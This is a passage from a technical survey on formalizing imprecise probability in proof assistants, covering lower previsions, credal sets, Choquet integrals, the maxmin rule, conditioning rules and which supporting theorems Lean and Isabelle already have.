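The two coins show why the sets should be convex. Flipping an extra fair coin, ignoring the result, and then running the two-coin program should be equivalent to just running the program. But an adversary who sees the extra coin can pick the first coin after heads and the second after tails. The probability of heads is then 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, which neither coin has. The extra flip therefore changes the program's result if that result is the set of two distributions, but not if it is the whole segment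 between them, which already contains 5/12.

Of the work in this section, this comes closest to formalizing credal sets as objects. A credal set must also be closed, and a theory of lower previsions needs the connection between sets and least expected values. Equations between programs don't depend on closedness or on that connection.

### Previsions in program semantics

Researchers in program semantics have long known about the connection to imprecise probability. Goubault-Larrecq's *An Introduction to Capacities, Games, and Previsions* (2007) uses previsions to give a meaning to programs with both random and demonic choice, and credits the concept to Walley's 1991 book. He was motivated by cryptography, where honest participants in a protocol may act at random while an attacker does the worst he can. In his semantics, a fair coin flip takes the mean of two payoffs and a demonic choice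 takes the minimum, just as in the rules for weakest preexpectations.

He also shows that the order of the choices matters. If the adversary chooses after seeing the coin flips, the result is a belief function. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the ball is red with probability 1/3, and otherwise the adversary chooses black or yellow. Lower previsions in general correspond to the opposite order. For the three horses, none of which has a better than even chance, the adversary names two and a fair coin then decides between them. This reproduces the horses' lower probabilities, which no belief function can match. Programs can make their choices in either order, so belief functions are too narrow for them.

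(Goubault-Larrecq's terms differ from the ones used here. His "capacities" need not be monotone, and he calls the monotone ones "games". The title of Bel-Games 2.0.0, with its "non-monotonic capacities", may follow the same usage.)

His slides contain a representation theorem that the formalizations lack. Under continuity conditions, and on suitable topological spaces, a normalized prevision is superadditive if and only if it is the minimum of the ordinary expectations above it. This is a version of the envelope theorem, but it is not formalized.

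### What a library could reuse

The MDP formalizations would be a good start for a theory of processes with imprecise probabilities, since they already contain a distribution over infinite paths for each scheduler. But each step uses a discrete distribution, so a step can't, for example, draw a length uniformly between 1 and 2 metres. The fixed-point theorems are also about total costs, not long-run averages along a path.

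Bøving and Matheja's payoffs run from 0 to infinity, whereas a gamble is bounded and can be negative. This is easy to fix for programs that always stop. If a gamble can lose up to 5, one can add 5 to every payoff, compute the guaranteed value and subtract 5. Someone would still have to prove that the result does not depend on the constant added.

The restriction on credal sets is a bigger limitation. The definition of an MDP allows any non-empty set of discrete distributions, because we can give one state a separate action for each member. But the theorem about demons requires finitely many actions. It therefore covers the urn, whose credal set is a segment with two ends, and any other set with finitely many corners. It doesn't cover a disc inside the triangle of all distributions on three outcomes, because the disc has infinitely many extreme points.

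More importantly, the soundness theorem starts from a set of schedulers and shows that the rules compute the minimum over it. The hard half of the envelope theorem starts only from prices that satisfy the coherence conditions, and its proof must produce a set of distributions from them without a program to supply it.

Conditioning would need a new definition. In Bøving and Matheja's version of pGCL, a program can observe that some condition holds. They define the conditional value of X as its weakest preexpectation divided by the liberal weakest preexpectation of 1. This is the ordinary conditional expectation if there is no adversary and the program always stops. With a demonic adversary, the numerator and denominator are minimized separately, and different schedulers may attain the two minima.

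In the urn example, suppose we observe that the ball is not yellow. For a bet on red, the numerator is 1/3 under every scheduler. The denominator is the least probability of "not yellow", which is also 1/3, because a scheduler can choose yellow whenever the ball is not red. The quotient is therefore 1. But if the scheduler chooses black instead, "not yellow" is certain and red still has probability 1/3. The lower probability of red given "not yellow" is thus 1/3, and to get it we have to divide for each distribution before taking the minimum.

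## What would a library have to prove first?

A library would first need the lower envelope theorem, by which a lower prevision is coherent exactly when it gives the least expected value over a credal set. The other central results, Schmeidler's theorem about the Choquet integral and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem about the maxmin rule, follow from the envelope theorem with some extra work. The proofs are short for finitely many outcomes and need little beyond separating hyperplanes. Extending them to infinitely many outcomes takes functional analysis, much of which Lean and Isabelle probably already have.

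### Coherence

The three conditions for coherence given earlier assume that every gamble has a price. Most people price only a few, so Walley's general definition applies to any collection of prices. Miranda explains it with a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10, 5 or 0 thousand euros on green, red or black. A second prize pays 0, 5 or 9 thousand on the same colours. If Jack pays 5 thousand for the first prize and 5.5 thousand for the second, he spends 10.5 thousand and gets back at most 10 thousand, so he loses money whichever colour he draws.

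A subtler mistake is to pay up to 5 for the first prize but refuse to sell the second for less than 6. Buying the first prize for 5 changes Jack's wealth by 5, 0 or −5. Selling the second for 5 would change it by 5, 0 or −4, which is at least as good for every colour. Since he accepts the first deal, he should also accept the second.

Coherence rules out both mistakes. For any gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ that have prices (repeats are allowed) and any whole number m ≥ 0, it requires

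sup over outcomes of [(f₁ − P(f₁)) + … + (fₙ − P(fₙ)) − m(f₀ − P(f₀))] ≥ 0.

When m = 0, this condition means that no combination of purchases loses money in every outcome. When m > 0, it means that the other purchases don't already justify a higher price for f₀. If the priced gambles form a linear space, the condition reduces to the three earlier ones, which serve as axioms from here on: P(f) ≥ inf f, P(λf) = λP(f) for every λ > 0, and P(f + g) ≥ P(f) + P(g).

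A few lemmas follow immediately. Since P(0) = 2P(0), we have P(0) = 0. For a constant c, the first axiom gives P(c) ≥ c and P(−c) ≥ −c, but the third gives P(c) + P(−c) ≤ 0, so P(c) = c. A similar argument shows that P(f + c) = P(f) + c. And if f ≥ g everywhere, then P(f) ≥ P(g) + P(f − g) ≥ P(g).

### The envelope theorem with finitely many outcomes

One direction is easy. Suppose P(f) is the least expected value of f over some non-empty set of distributions. The first two axioms hold because an expected value is never below the worst payoff and scales with the gamble. The third holds because f and g can each have a different worst distribution, whereas the expected value of f + g is taken under a single distribution.

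For the other direction, suppose P satisfies the axioms and f is a gamble. We need a distribution p with E_p(f) = P(f) and E_p(g) ≥ P(g) for every other gamble g. With n outcomes, a gamble is a point in n-dimensional space. Let K be the set of gambles g with P(g) > 0, and let h = f − P(f).

1. K is convex, by the second and third axioms. It doesn't contain h, because P(h) = P(f) − P(f) = 0.
2. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a non-zero vector w such that w·g ≥ w·h for every g in K.
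3. If g is in K, so is every positive multiple of g. If w·g were negative, a large multiple would push it below w·h, so w·g ≥ 0. Tiny multiples bring w·g as close to 0 as we like, so w·h ≤ 0.
4. K contains the gamble that pays 1 on one outcome and a tiny ε > 0 on the others, since its worst payoff is positive. Letting ε shrink to 0 shows that the corresponding coordinate of w is at least 0. We can therefore divide w by the sum of its coordinates to get a distribution p.
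5. For any g and any ε > 0, the gamble g − P(g) + ε has price ε and so is in K. Hence E_p(g) ≥ P(g) − ε for every ε, which means E_p(g) ≥ P(g). In particular E_p(f) ≥ P(f), and step 3 gives E_p(f) ≤ P(f), so the two are equal.

The credal set consists of all distributions p with E_p(g) ≥ P(g) for every gamble g. It is closed and convex because each inequality defines a closed half-space. No other closed convex set gives the same lower expectations P(g). A hyperplane separates a closed convex set from any distribution outside it, and the hyperplane's coefficients form a gamble with a lower expectation under that distribution than under any member of the set.

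The same duality works when Jack has priced only some of the prizes. Suppose he will pay 5 for the first prize and 4 for the second, and a third pays 2, 3 or 4 depending on the colour. Buying the third prize for 2.8 is at least as good, for every colour, as buying a fifth of the second at his price, so he should be willing to pay at least 2.8. His existing prices don't commit him to paying more, because the distribution (0.2, 0.8, 0) is consistent with both of them and gives the third prize an expected value of exactly 2.8. Walley calls 2.8 the natural extension of Jack's prices to the third prize. A proof assistant can check both steps by arithmetic once somebody supplies the fraction 1/5 and the distribution.

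Even in this example, the credal set is easy to get slightly wrong. Miranda supposes that the urn holds ten balls, lists the 12 compositions that respect both prices, and identifies their convex hull with the credal set. But the distribution (5/9, 0, 4/9) also respects both prices, since under it the first prize has an expected value of about 5.6 and the second exactly 4. It lies outside the hull because it gives green a probability above 1/2, which none of the 12 compositions does. The full credal set is therefore larger than the hull, which relies on the extra information that there are ten balls, and the two give different prices for a bet against green.

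### What changes with infinitely many outcomes

Most of the proof still works, but step 2 needs a different theorem. In an infinite-dimensional space, a hyperplane can't always separate a point from a convex set that doesn't contain it. The Hahn–Banach theorem provides a separating hyperplane if the set has an interior point. The constant gamble 1 is an interior point of K, because any gamble that stays within 1/2 of it pays at least 1/2 everywhere and so has a positive price.

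The extension form of Hahn–Banach gives a shorter proof and may suit a proof assistant better. Define the upper prevision by U(g) = −P(−g). On the multiples of f, set L(tf) = tP(f), which never exceeds U(tf). The theorem extends L to a linear functional on all gambles that never exceeds U. Then L(g) = −L(−g) ≥ −U(−g) = P(g) for every g, and L(f) = P(f), as required.

The functional L is an expected value, but the probability behind it may be only finitely additive. For example, let the outcomes be the natural numbers, and let P(f) be the lim inf of f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. This P satisfies all three axioms, and for every n it gives price 1 to a bet that the number is larger than n. A distribution consistent with these prices must give each single number probability 0 but the whole set probability 1, which no countably additive distribution can do. The envelope theorem is therefore false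 for bounded gambles on an infinite set if a library allows only countably additive probability measures.

Defining "closed" also requires a topology, usually the weak-* topology, in which distributions converge when the expected value of every gamble converges. According to Miranda's survey, coherent lower previsions then correspond one-to-one to non-empty closed convex sets of finitely additive probabilities. The set of all finitely additive probabilities is compact in this topology, by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, so every gamble attains its least expected value on a closed set of them. The existence half of the envelope theorem doesn't depend on the topology, because Hahn–Banach directly produces a distribution that attains the minimum, so a library could prove that half first.

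To get countably additive distributions, we can restrict the gambles instead. If the space is compact and the gambles are continuous, then by the Riesz representation theorem every functional L of this kind is the expected value under an ordinary probability measure. In the lim inf example, we can make the space compact by adding a point at infinity. The continuous gambles are then those whose payoffs converge to their payoff at infinity, and the lim inf is the expected value under the distribution that puts all its mass on that point.

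If the space isn't compact, a closed set of countably additive distributions needn't be compact either. On the real line, for example, the sequence of distributions that put all their mass on 1, then 2, then 3, and so on has no convergent subsequence. Prokhorov's theorem identifies the sets that avoid this problem. *Formalized Foundations for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Hirata, 2025) proves a version of the theorem in Isabelle, in which a uniformly bounded set of finite measures is relatively compact if and only if it is tight. A set of probability distributions is tight if, for any ε > 0, a single compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the set.

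### The Choquet integral and the core

By Schmeidler's theorem, a capacity v is 2-monotone if and only if the Choquet integral of every gamble against v equals the gamble's least expected value over the core of v. The proof again starts with finitely many outcomes.

Suppose v is 2-monotone. Every distribution p in the core gives each event "f is at least t" at least the value that v gives it. Integrating over t shows that E_p(f) is at least the Choquet integral. This half of the result holds for any capacity with a nonempty core.

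For equality we need one suitable member of the core. List the outcomes ω₁, …, ωₙ in order of decreasing payoff, and let A_k contain the first k of them. Define p(ω_k) = v(A_k) − v(A_{k−1}). Then p(A_k) = v(A_k) for every k, so every layer counts the same under p as under v, and E_p(f) equals the Choquet integral. It remains to show that p is in the core, i.e. that p(B) ≥ v(B) for every event B. We use induction on the size of B. Let ω_k be the last outcome of B in the list, and let B′ be B without ω_k. The union of B and A_{k−1} is A_k, and their intersection is B′, so 2-monotonicity gives

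v(A_k) + v(B′) ≥ v(B) + v(A_{k−1}).

Rearranging gives v(B) ≤ p(ω_k) + v(B′) ≤ p(ω_k) + p(B′) = p(B). *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) uses the same fact, that one member of the core can match v on a whole family of events at once, and credits it to Choquet (1953).

The converse has a one-line proof. The Choquet integral of the sum of a bet on A and a bet on B is v(A or B) + v(A and B). If the integral is a least expected value, it is superadditive, so v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B).

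For infinitely many outcomes, one can first apply the finite theorem to gambles that take finitely many values, which shows that the Choquet integral is superadditive on them. Every gamble is a uniform limit of such gambles, so the integral is a coherent lower prevision on all gambles. By the envelope theorem, the integral of a gamble is then its least expected value over the core, the set of finitely additive probabilities whose expected values are never below the integral. The argument needs none of the continuity conditions in the two Lean definitions of a Choquet capacity.

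The word "core" matters because many credal sets are smaller than the core of their own lower probability. One example is the segment between (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which are the probabilities of green, red and black in two of Miranda's 12 compositions. The gamble (2, 1, 0), Jack's first prize in units of 5,000 euros, has expected value 1.1 at the first endpoint and 1.0 at the second, so its least expected value on the segment is 1.0.

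| Event | Least probability on the segment |
|---|---|
| green | 0.2 |
| red | 0 |
| black | 0.1 |
| green or red | 0.5 |
| green or black | 0.3 |
| red or black | 0.5 |

The gamble pays at least 1 on "green or red" and at least 2 on "green", so its Choquet integral is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, below 1.0. The capacity in the table is 2-monotone. The condition holds with equality for "green or red" and "red or black" (1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5), and the other cases are as easy to check.

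This is consistent with Schmeidler's theorem, because the core is a parallelogram and our segment is only one of its diagonals. The other two corners are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The first comes from the construction in the proof and gives the gamble an expected value of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. It gives every event at least the probability in the table, but it isn't on the segment.

This example shows that a lemma in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) is missing a hypothesis. The paper defines a way to measure the distance between capacities. Its Lemma 5 states that the Choquet integral with respect to the lower probability of a credal set is at most the least expected value over that set, with equality if the lower probability is 2-monotone. The paper allows the credal set to be any compact set of distributions whose least probabilities match the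 lower probability, so it does not have to be the core. The segment is compact and its lower probability is 2-monotone, so the lemma implies equality, but the Choquet integral is 0.7 and the least expected value is 1.0.

The lemma's inequality is correct, and Chau and colleagues prove it in full. For the equality, they only cite a lemma from Freddy Delbaen's 1974 article on convex games, which presumably concerns the core. Adding the assumption that the credal set is the core makes the statement correct. Their distance doesn't depend on the equality, because they define it directly with Choquet integrals. The equality also holds for one of their main examples, the contamination model, which mixes a fixed distribution P (with weight 1 − ε) with an arbitrary one. The credal set is the core in this model because, if a distribution gives every event at least (1 − ε) times its probability under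 P, subtracting (1 − ε)P from it leaves a non-negative measure of total mass ε.

The missing hypothesis matters even with three outcomes, where the lower probability of any credal set is automatically 2-monotone. For two overlapping events such as "green or red" and "green or black", the proof uses the distribution that gives green its least probability. Under this distribution, the probabilities of the two events add up to 1 plus that least probability, and this total must be at least the sum of their lower probabilities. The proof for disjoint events is easier. Every credal set on three outcomes that is smaller than its core is therefore a counterexample to the equality.

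Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* illustrates the problem with another pair of credal sets, for a soup can that may land topside up, on its side or topside down. One set is a hexagon, which is the core here, and the other is a triangle inside it. They have the same lower and upper probabilities, but the highest expected value of the gamble that pays 1 for "side" and −1 for "topside down" is 0.45 over the hexagon and 0.35 over the triangle.

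The problem disappears with two outcomes, because a credal set is then just an interval of probabilities for one of them. Similarly, *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) states that the maxmin rule and the Choquet integral for 2-monotone capacities describe the same preferences in two dimensions, but that the maxmin rule is more general in higher dimensions.

### The theorem about the maxmin rule

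Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a person's ranking of acts. An act assigns to each state of the world a lottery with finitely many prizes. They first state the theorem for acts that take only finitely many values. The notation f ≽ g means that the person likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means that she strictly prefers f, and f ~ g means that she is indifferent. The following axioms apply to any acts f, g and h.

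1. *Weak order.* Either f ≽ g or g ≽ f. If f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
2. *Certainty-independence.* If h is constant and 0 < α < 1, then f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
3. *Continuity.* If f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse than g.
4. *Monotonicity.* If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If f ~ g and 0 < α < 1, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f.
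6. *Non-degeneracy.* The person is not indifferent between all acts.

The second axiom requires h to be constant because mixing with a non-constant act can reverse a maxmin ranking. On the segment above, a bet on green is worth 0.2 and a bet on red is worth 0. An equal mixture of green and black is worth 0.15, while an equal mixture of red and black is worth 0.25 because red and black hedge each other.

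By the theorem, the first five axioms hold if and only if the person follows the maxmin rule for some affine utility function u and some non-empty, closed and convex set C of finitely additive probabilities. The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit, and C is unique if the sixth axiom also holds.

It is routine to check that the maxmin rule satisfies the axioms. The proof that the axioms imply the rule has four main steps:

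- For constant acts, certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies u.
- Each act f is as good as some constant act, and the utility of that constant act becomes the value J(f).
- J(f) depends only on the utilities that f yields in each state, so we can write it as I(a), where a is the function from states to utilities. I is monotone and superadditive, it scales with a, and adding a constant to a adds the same constant to I(a). It also extends continuously to all bounded measurable functions.
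- A separation argument then gives a closed convex set C such that I(a) is the least expected value of a over C.

Superadditivity is the interesting part of the third step because the fifth axiom applies only to acts that the person ranks equally. If I(a) = I(b), uncertainty aversion implies that half of a plus half of b is worth at least I(a), which is what we need. If I(a) is larger than I(b), we add the difference to b as a constant. I now gives both functions the same value, so the first case applies. We can then subtract the constant, because adding a constant to a function changes its value under I by the same amount.

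The functional I satisfies the three coherence axioms, so the fourth step is an instance of the envelope theorem. A library that already had it could leave out most of the analysis. Lean and Isabelle both have the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but somebody would have to check whether their versions allow lotteries over an arbitrary set of prizes. The remaining steps are mostly algebra with mixtures.

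Uniqueness also comes from separation. If C₁ and C₂ are different sets, one of them, say C₁, contains a distribution outside the other. Separating that distribution from C₂ gives an act f whose value is lower under C₁ than under C₂. A person comparing f with a constant act whose utility equals the lower value would be indifferent under C₁ but would strictly prefer f under C₂, so the two sets give different rankings.

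### Which definition should come first?

For finitely many outcomes, the definitions fit in a few lines. Morrison, in *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, points out that Mathlib's `stdSimplex` is the natural model of a mixed strategy, and it serves equally well for any distribution on a finite set. In Lean, the definitions could look roughly like this:

```lean
variable {Ω : Type*} [Fintype Ω] [Nonempty Ω]

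structure LowerPrevision (Ω : Type*) where
  toFun : (Ω → ℝ) → ℝ
  inf_le : ∀ f, (⨅ ω, f ω) ≤ toFun f
  scale : ∀ (c : ℝ) f, 0 < c → toFun (c • f) = c * toFun f
  superadd : ∀ f g, toFun f + toFun g ≤ toFun (f + g)

structure CredalSet (Ω : Type*) [Fintype Ω] where
  carrier : Set (Ω → ℝ)
  subset : carrier ⊆ stdSimplex ℝ Ω
  nonempty : carrier.Nonempty
  convex : Convex ℝ carrier
  closed : IsClosed carrier

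structure Capacity (Ω : Type*) where
  toFun : Set Ω → ℝ
  empty : toFun ∅ = 0
  univ : toFun Set.univ = 1
  mono : ∀ A B, A ⊆ B → toFun A ≤ toFun B

noncomputable def lowerExp (C : CredalSet Ω) (f : Ω → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sInf ((fun p => ∑ ω, p ω * f ω) '' C.carrier)

def core (v : Capacity Ω) : Set (Ω → ℝ) :=
  {p | p ∈ stdSimplex ℝ Ω ∧
    ∀ A : Finset Ω, v.toFun (A : Set Ω) ≤ ∑ ω ∈ A, p ω}

theorem lower_envelope (P : LowerPrevision Ω) :
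    ∃! C : CredalSet Ω, ∀ f, P.toFun f = lowerExp C f := sorry
```

The definition of `lowerExp` collects the expected values of f in a set, then takes the infimum of that set. This avoids the problem with the nested infimum described earlier. In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof.

Capacities would be the worst starting point for a general theory because they can't distinguish the segment from the parallelogram. A library that built its lower expectations on capacities couldn't express the segment's value of 1.0 for the gamble (2, 1, 0). *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states Schmeidler's result on which functionals a capacity can represent. A functional is a Choquet integral if and only if it is monotone, gives the constant gamble 1 the value 1, and is additive for gambles that never move in opposite directions. The segment's lower prevision violates the last condition.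 The gamble (2, 1, 0) is the sum of a bet on green and a bet on "green or red", which never move in opposite directions, but the two bets are worth 0.2 and 0.5 while their sum is worth 1.0.

Credal sets are more familiar, and they are the most natural choice for conditioning, where we want to update each distribution separately. Their disadvantage is that, on an infinite space, whoever writes the definition has to choose early between finitely and countably additive distributions, and then choose a topology. Anyone who later needs a different version would have to redo much of the work.

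Lower previsions avoid this because their three axioms require only bounded functions and real numbers. With small changes, the axioms also cover a smaller space of gambles, such as the continuous ones, so the library can prove different representation theorems for different spaces. Weakest preexpectations also fit this approach, since program verification already produces functionals. It therefore seems best to define lower previsions first, derive credal sets from them through the envelope theorem, and treat a 2-monotone capacity as a special way to build a lower prevision.

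Wheeler argues for starting instead with the set of gambles that a person finds acceptable. A lower prevision doesn't record whether she would accept a gamble at exactly its price, which matters when conditioning on events of probability zero. These sets would be a sensible later addition, but the three theorems above don't need them.

### Which prerequisites already exist?

The finite theorems need only finite-dimensional convex geometry, and linear programming duality would be enough for a finite list of prices. The general theorems need the functional analysis described above.

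Many applications also need a minimax theorem to find the best act. Over the segment, betting on green guarantees 0.2 and betting on red guarantees 0, but betting on green with probability 0.7 and on red otherwise guarantees 0.35. No randomization can guarantee more, because the midpoint of the segment gives green and red a probability of 0.35 each. A minimax theorem shows that, in general, the most we can guarantee by randomizing equals the least that the adversary can limit us to by choosing a distribution first.

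Komiya (1988), in *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem*, gives a short proof of a very general version, due to Maurice Sion. Let X be a compact convex set and Y a convex set, each in a topological vector space. Suppose that F(x, y) is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in x, and upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in y. Then

min over x of sup over y of F(x, y) = sup over y of min over x of F(x, y).

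Here, X is a credal set, Y is the set of randomized acts, and F is the expected payoff, which is linear in each variable. Mathlib contains this theorem, with a proof that follows Komiya. It also has a version that gives an optimal pair when both sets are compact. The spaces can be infinite-dimensional, so the theorem should apply to credal sets with the weak-* topology. The formalization seems fairly recent, as the Lean community (2025) was still discussing part of it in September 2025.

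Isabelle has the strongest documented results on the measure-theoretic side. Hirata proves Prokhorov's theorem, and along the way the Riesz representation theorem and a special case of Banach–Alaoglu. The Riesz proof takes about nine pages in Walter Rudin's textbook and more than 2,100 lines in Isabelle. According to Hirata, Mathlib's development of weak convergence was narrower in early 2025 and did not include Prokhorov's theorem. Mathlib may have caught up since.

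In the table, "believed present" means that a theorem is generally known to be in a library, but that nobody compared its current statement with what imprecise probability needs.

| Theorem | What it is needed for | Lean (Mathlib) | Isabelle | Rocq | Mizar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn–Banach | Envelope theorem on infinite spaces | Believed present | Believed present | Not checked | Believed present |
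| Banach–Alaoglu | Attained minima over weak-* closed credal sets | Believed present | Special case proved | Not checked | Not checked |
| Riesz representation | Countably additive distributions, for continuous gambles | Believed present | Proved | Not checked | Not checked |
| Prokhorov | Compact sets of countably additive distributions | Absent in early 2025; not checked since | Proved | Not checked | Not checked |
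| Sion's minimax theorem | Best randomized acts against a credal set | Proved | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

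## Why do existing probability libraries not cover the theory?

The best-documented explanation is that library developers add what somebody currently needs, and hardly anyone has needed this theory. The design of Mathlib's probability library also matters, because few of its theorems apply directly to lower expectations. Disagreements about how to condition and combine credal sets could explain why those operations are missing, but not why the basic definitions are. None of the sources addresses why imprecise probability is absent, so each explanation rests partly on inference.

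### Mathlib's design

Mathlib builds probability on measures, which are additive. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes how Mathlib uses Markov kernels more heavily than most textbooks do. A Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution on one space to each point of another, subject to a measurability condition. In Degenne's example, good weather follows a good day with probability 0.8 and a bad day with probability 0.4. Composing two kernels involves integrating, which here gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 that the weather is good two days after a good day.

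His main theorem about kernels, the disintegration theorem, goes in the opposite direction. Under mild conditions, it splits a joint distribution of two quantities into the distribution of one and a kernel for the other. Recombining the two parts gives exactly the original joint distribution. Mathlib uses this split to define conditional distributions.

Calculating a lower expectation in two steps, by conditioning first, can give a different value from calculating it directly. In Ellsberg's urn, red has lower probability 1/3. If we condition each distribution separately, the lower probability of red is 1/3 given "not yellow" and 0 given "yellow". A gamble that pays these two values has lower expectation 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, because "not yellow" has lower probability 1/3. This is below the original 1/3 because the two steps use different worst cases. Red is least probable given "not yellow" if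 there are no yellow balls, but "not yellow" is least probable if there are no black ones.

Most of the library's lemmas would fail for lower expectations, though this is an inference from Degenne's definitions, since he doesn't discuss imprecise probability. The lemmas still hold for each member of a credal set, at least if it is countably additive, because it is then an ordinary measure. Bøving and Matheja relied on this when they constructed one distribution over infinite paths for each scheduler. The library's design makes the theory harder to add, but someone could still define a set of probability measures and take a minimum over it.

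### Demand and people

Degenne gives several examples of developers waiting to add a concept until someone needs it. He left out σ-finite kernels, a class found in the literature, until "a concrete use case" turns up. He defined conditional independence only for standard Borel spaces, which include most spaces in applied mathematics, and would revisit this if someone needed a more general definition. Entropy entered Lean through a project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets that are nearly closed under addition. When he wrote, nobody had yet proposed adding entropy to Mathlib.

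The formalizations described in earlier sections cover only the theorems that their projects required. People added Choquet capacities to Lean as a tool for ordinary measure theory, and they formalized weakest preexpectations to verify randomized programs.

"Nobody needed it" is only a tentative explanation, because it can account for almost anything a library lacks. Need is also not the only criterion. Degenne wanted a general-purpose theory of kernels, and he mentions results that are ready in case somebody wants them later. Still, the explanation predicts that a project that depended on the envelope theorem would soon prove it, and the earlier sections suggest that the proof would not be long.

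It may also be that few people know both imprecise probability and proof assistants. This is a conjecture, since no source used here counts such people. One could test it by checking how many researchers who publish on imprecise probability have also contributed to the main proof libraries. The two groups have some contact through research on programming languages, and Bel-Games, written by three people, shows that a small team can get quite far.

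### Three ways to condition the urn

For an ordinary probability, Bayes' rule determines how to condition on an event of positive probability. For credal sets there are several rules, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares three of them. For example, if someone draws a ball from the urn and reports that it is not yellow, each rule gives a way to work out how probable it is that the ball is red.

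- The generalized Bayes rule conditions each distribution separately. If black has probability b, red gets (1/3) / (1/3 + b). This is 1 when b = 0 and 1/3 when b = 2/3, so red has a probability between 1/3 and 1.
- Dempster's rule divides upper probabilities. For red this gives (1/3) / 1 = 1/3, and for black (2/3) / 1 = 2/3. Red therefore has probability exactly 1/3.
- The Geometric rule divides lower probabilities. For red this gives (1/3) / (1/3) = 1, so red is certain.

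The last two answers follow from the urn's masses, which are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Dempster's rule removes yellow from the second set and leaves the set's full 2/3 on black, as if the urn had no yellow balls. The Geometric rule discards the second set because it isn't contained in "not yellow", which amounts to assuming that none of the balls are black.

The Geometric rule is already in a proof assistant under another name. If the program always stops, the rule's lower probability is the same quotient as Bøving and Matheja's conditional value, which also came to 1 for a bet on red.

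Each rule can give strange results. Gong and Meng illustrate this with three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard can name either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. A's probability of survival is 1/3 before he asks. Whichever name he hears, Dempster's rule raises it to exactly 1/2 and the Geometric rule lowers it to 0.

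If A bets by Dempster's rule, he is certain to lose money. Before asking, he would pay 0.65 for a bet that returns 1 if he dies, since he thinks this has probability 2/3. After either answer, he would pay 0.49 for a bet that returns 1 if he lives. He has then paid 1.14 in total and gets back 1. The generalized Bayes rule avoids this loss, but whatever the guard says, it replaces A's precise probability of living, 1/3, with the interval from 0 to 1/2. This effect, which A can foresee before he asks, is called dilation.

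The generalized Bayes rule also needs care in Lean. Mathlib sets both 0/0 and the infimum of an empty set of real numbers to 0, a kind of default that Degenne calls a standard trick. Suppose we define the lower conditional probability as the least quotient over the whole credal set, and condition the urn on "yellow". The distribution with no yellow balls gives 0/0, so the lower probability of yellow given yellow is 0 instead of 1. The definition has to exclude distributions that give the evidence probability 0, as Gong and Meng do in an example where this problem arises.

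### Two credal sets have several joint sets

Combining two uncertain quantities also involves a choice. Lynch (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, describes several ways to make a joint set of distributions from two separate sets. The joint set can include only products of one distribution from each set, which assumes that the quantities are independent, or it can include every joint distribution whose marginals lie in the given sets. He adds that there are useful asymmetric versions.

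Suppose two coins each land heads with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. How probable is it that they land the same way?

| Assumption | Probability of a match |
|---|---|
| The coins are independent | 1/2 to 5/9 |
| An adversary sets the second coin's probability after seeing the first result | 5/12 to 11/18 |
| None about how the coins are related | 0 to 1 |

The adversary's version is asymmetric. Once we know the first result, the second coin still has a probability of heads between 1/3 and 1/2. But learning the second result can move the first coin's probability of heads outside its original range. Suppose the first coin is fair, and the adversary gives the second coin a probability of heads of 1/2 if the first lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails. If the second coin lands heads, the probability that the first landed heads is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6) = 3/5.

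Mathlib defines independence by a product formula for a single measure, so its definition doesn't determine which of these options to use. In the independent version, a mixture of two products is usually not a product, so we have to add the mixtures to get a credal set. The coins are correlated in some of them, but adding these mixtures doesn't change the range in the table.

### Why the usual categorical treatment fails

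Category theorists often study probability through Markov categories, in which one can run random processes in sequence or side by side and copy or discard their results. Markov kernels form such a category, but convex sets of distributions do not, because no way of forming joint sets meets all the requirements. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows the problem with two short programs.

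Both programs print red, green or blue. They can flip a fair coin, and they can draw "true" or "false" from a fresh urn whose composition is completely unknown.

The shared-draw program makes one unknown draw and flips the coin. If the draw is true, it prints red. Otherwise it prints green on heads and blue on tails. Its credal set is the line segment between the distribution that gives red probability 1 and the distribution that gives green and blue probability 1/2 each.

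The separate-draws program uses one unknown draw if the coin lands heads and a different one if it lands tails, so it can also print, for example, red on heads and blue on tails. Its credal set has four corners and contains the segment. A gamble that pays 1 on green and −1 on blue has expected value 0 under the shared-draw program, but its expected value can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2 under the separate-draws program.

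Two plausible rules imply that the programs are the same. By the first rule, draws that don't depend on each other can trade places, and we can add or remove a draw whose result goes unused. The second rule lets us move a draw that occurs in both branches of an if-then-else to a point before the split. We can then transform one program into the other:

1. In the shared-draw program, flip the coin first.
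2. Move the unknown draw into the two branches, so that each branch has its own.
3. Give each branch the other's draw as well, without using it.
4. Move both draws back to the start. This is the separate-draws program.

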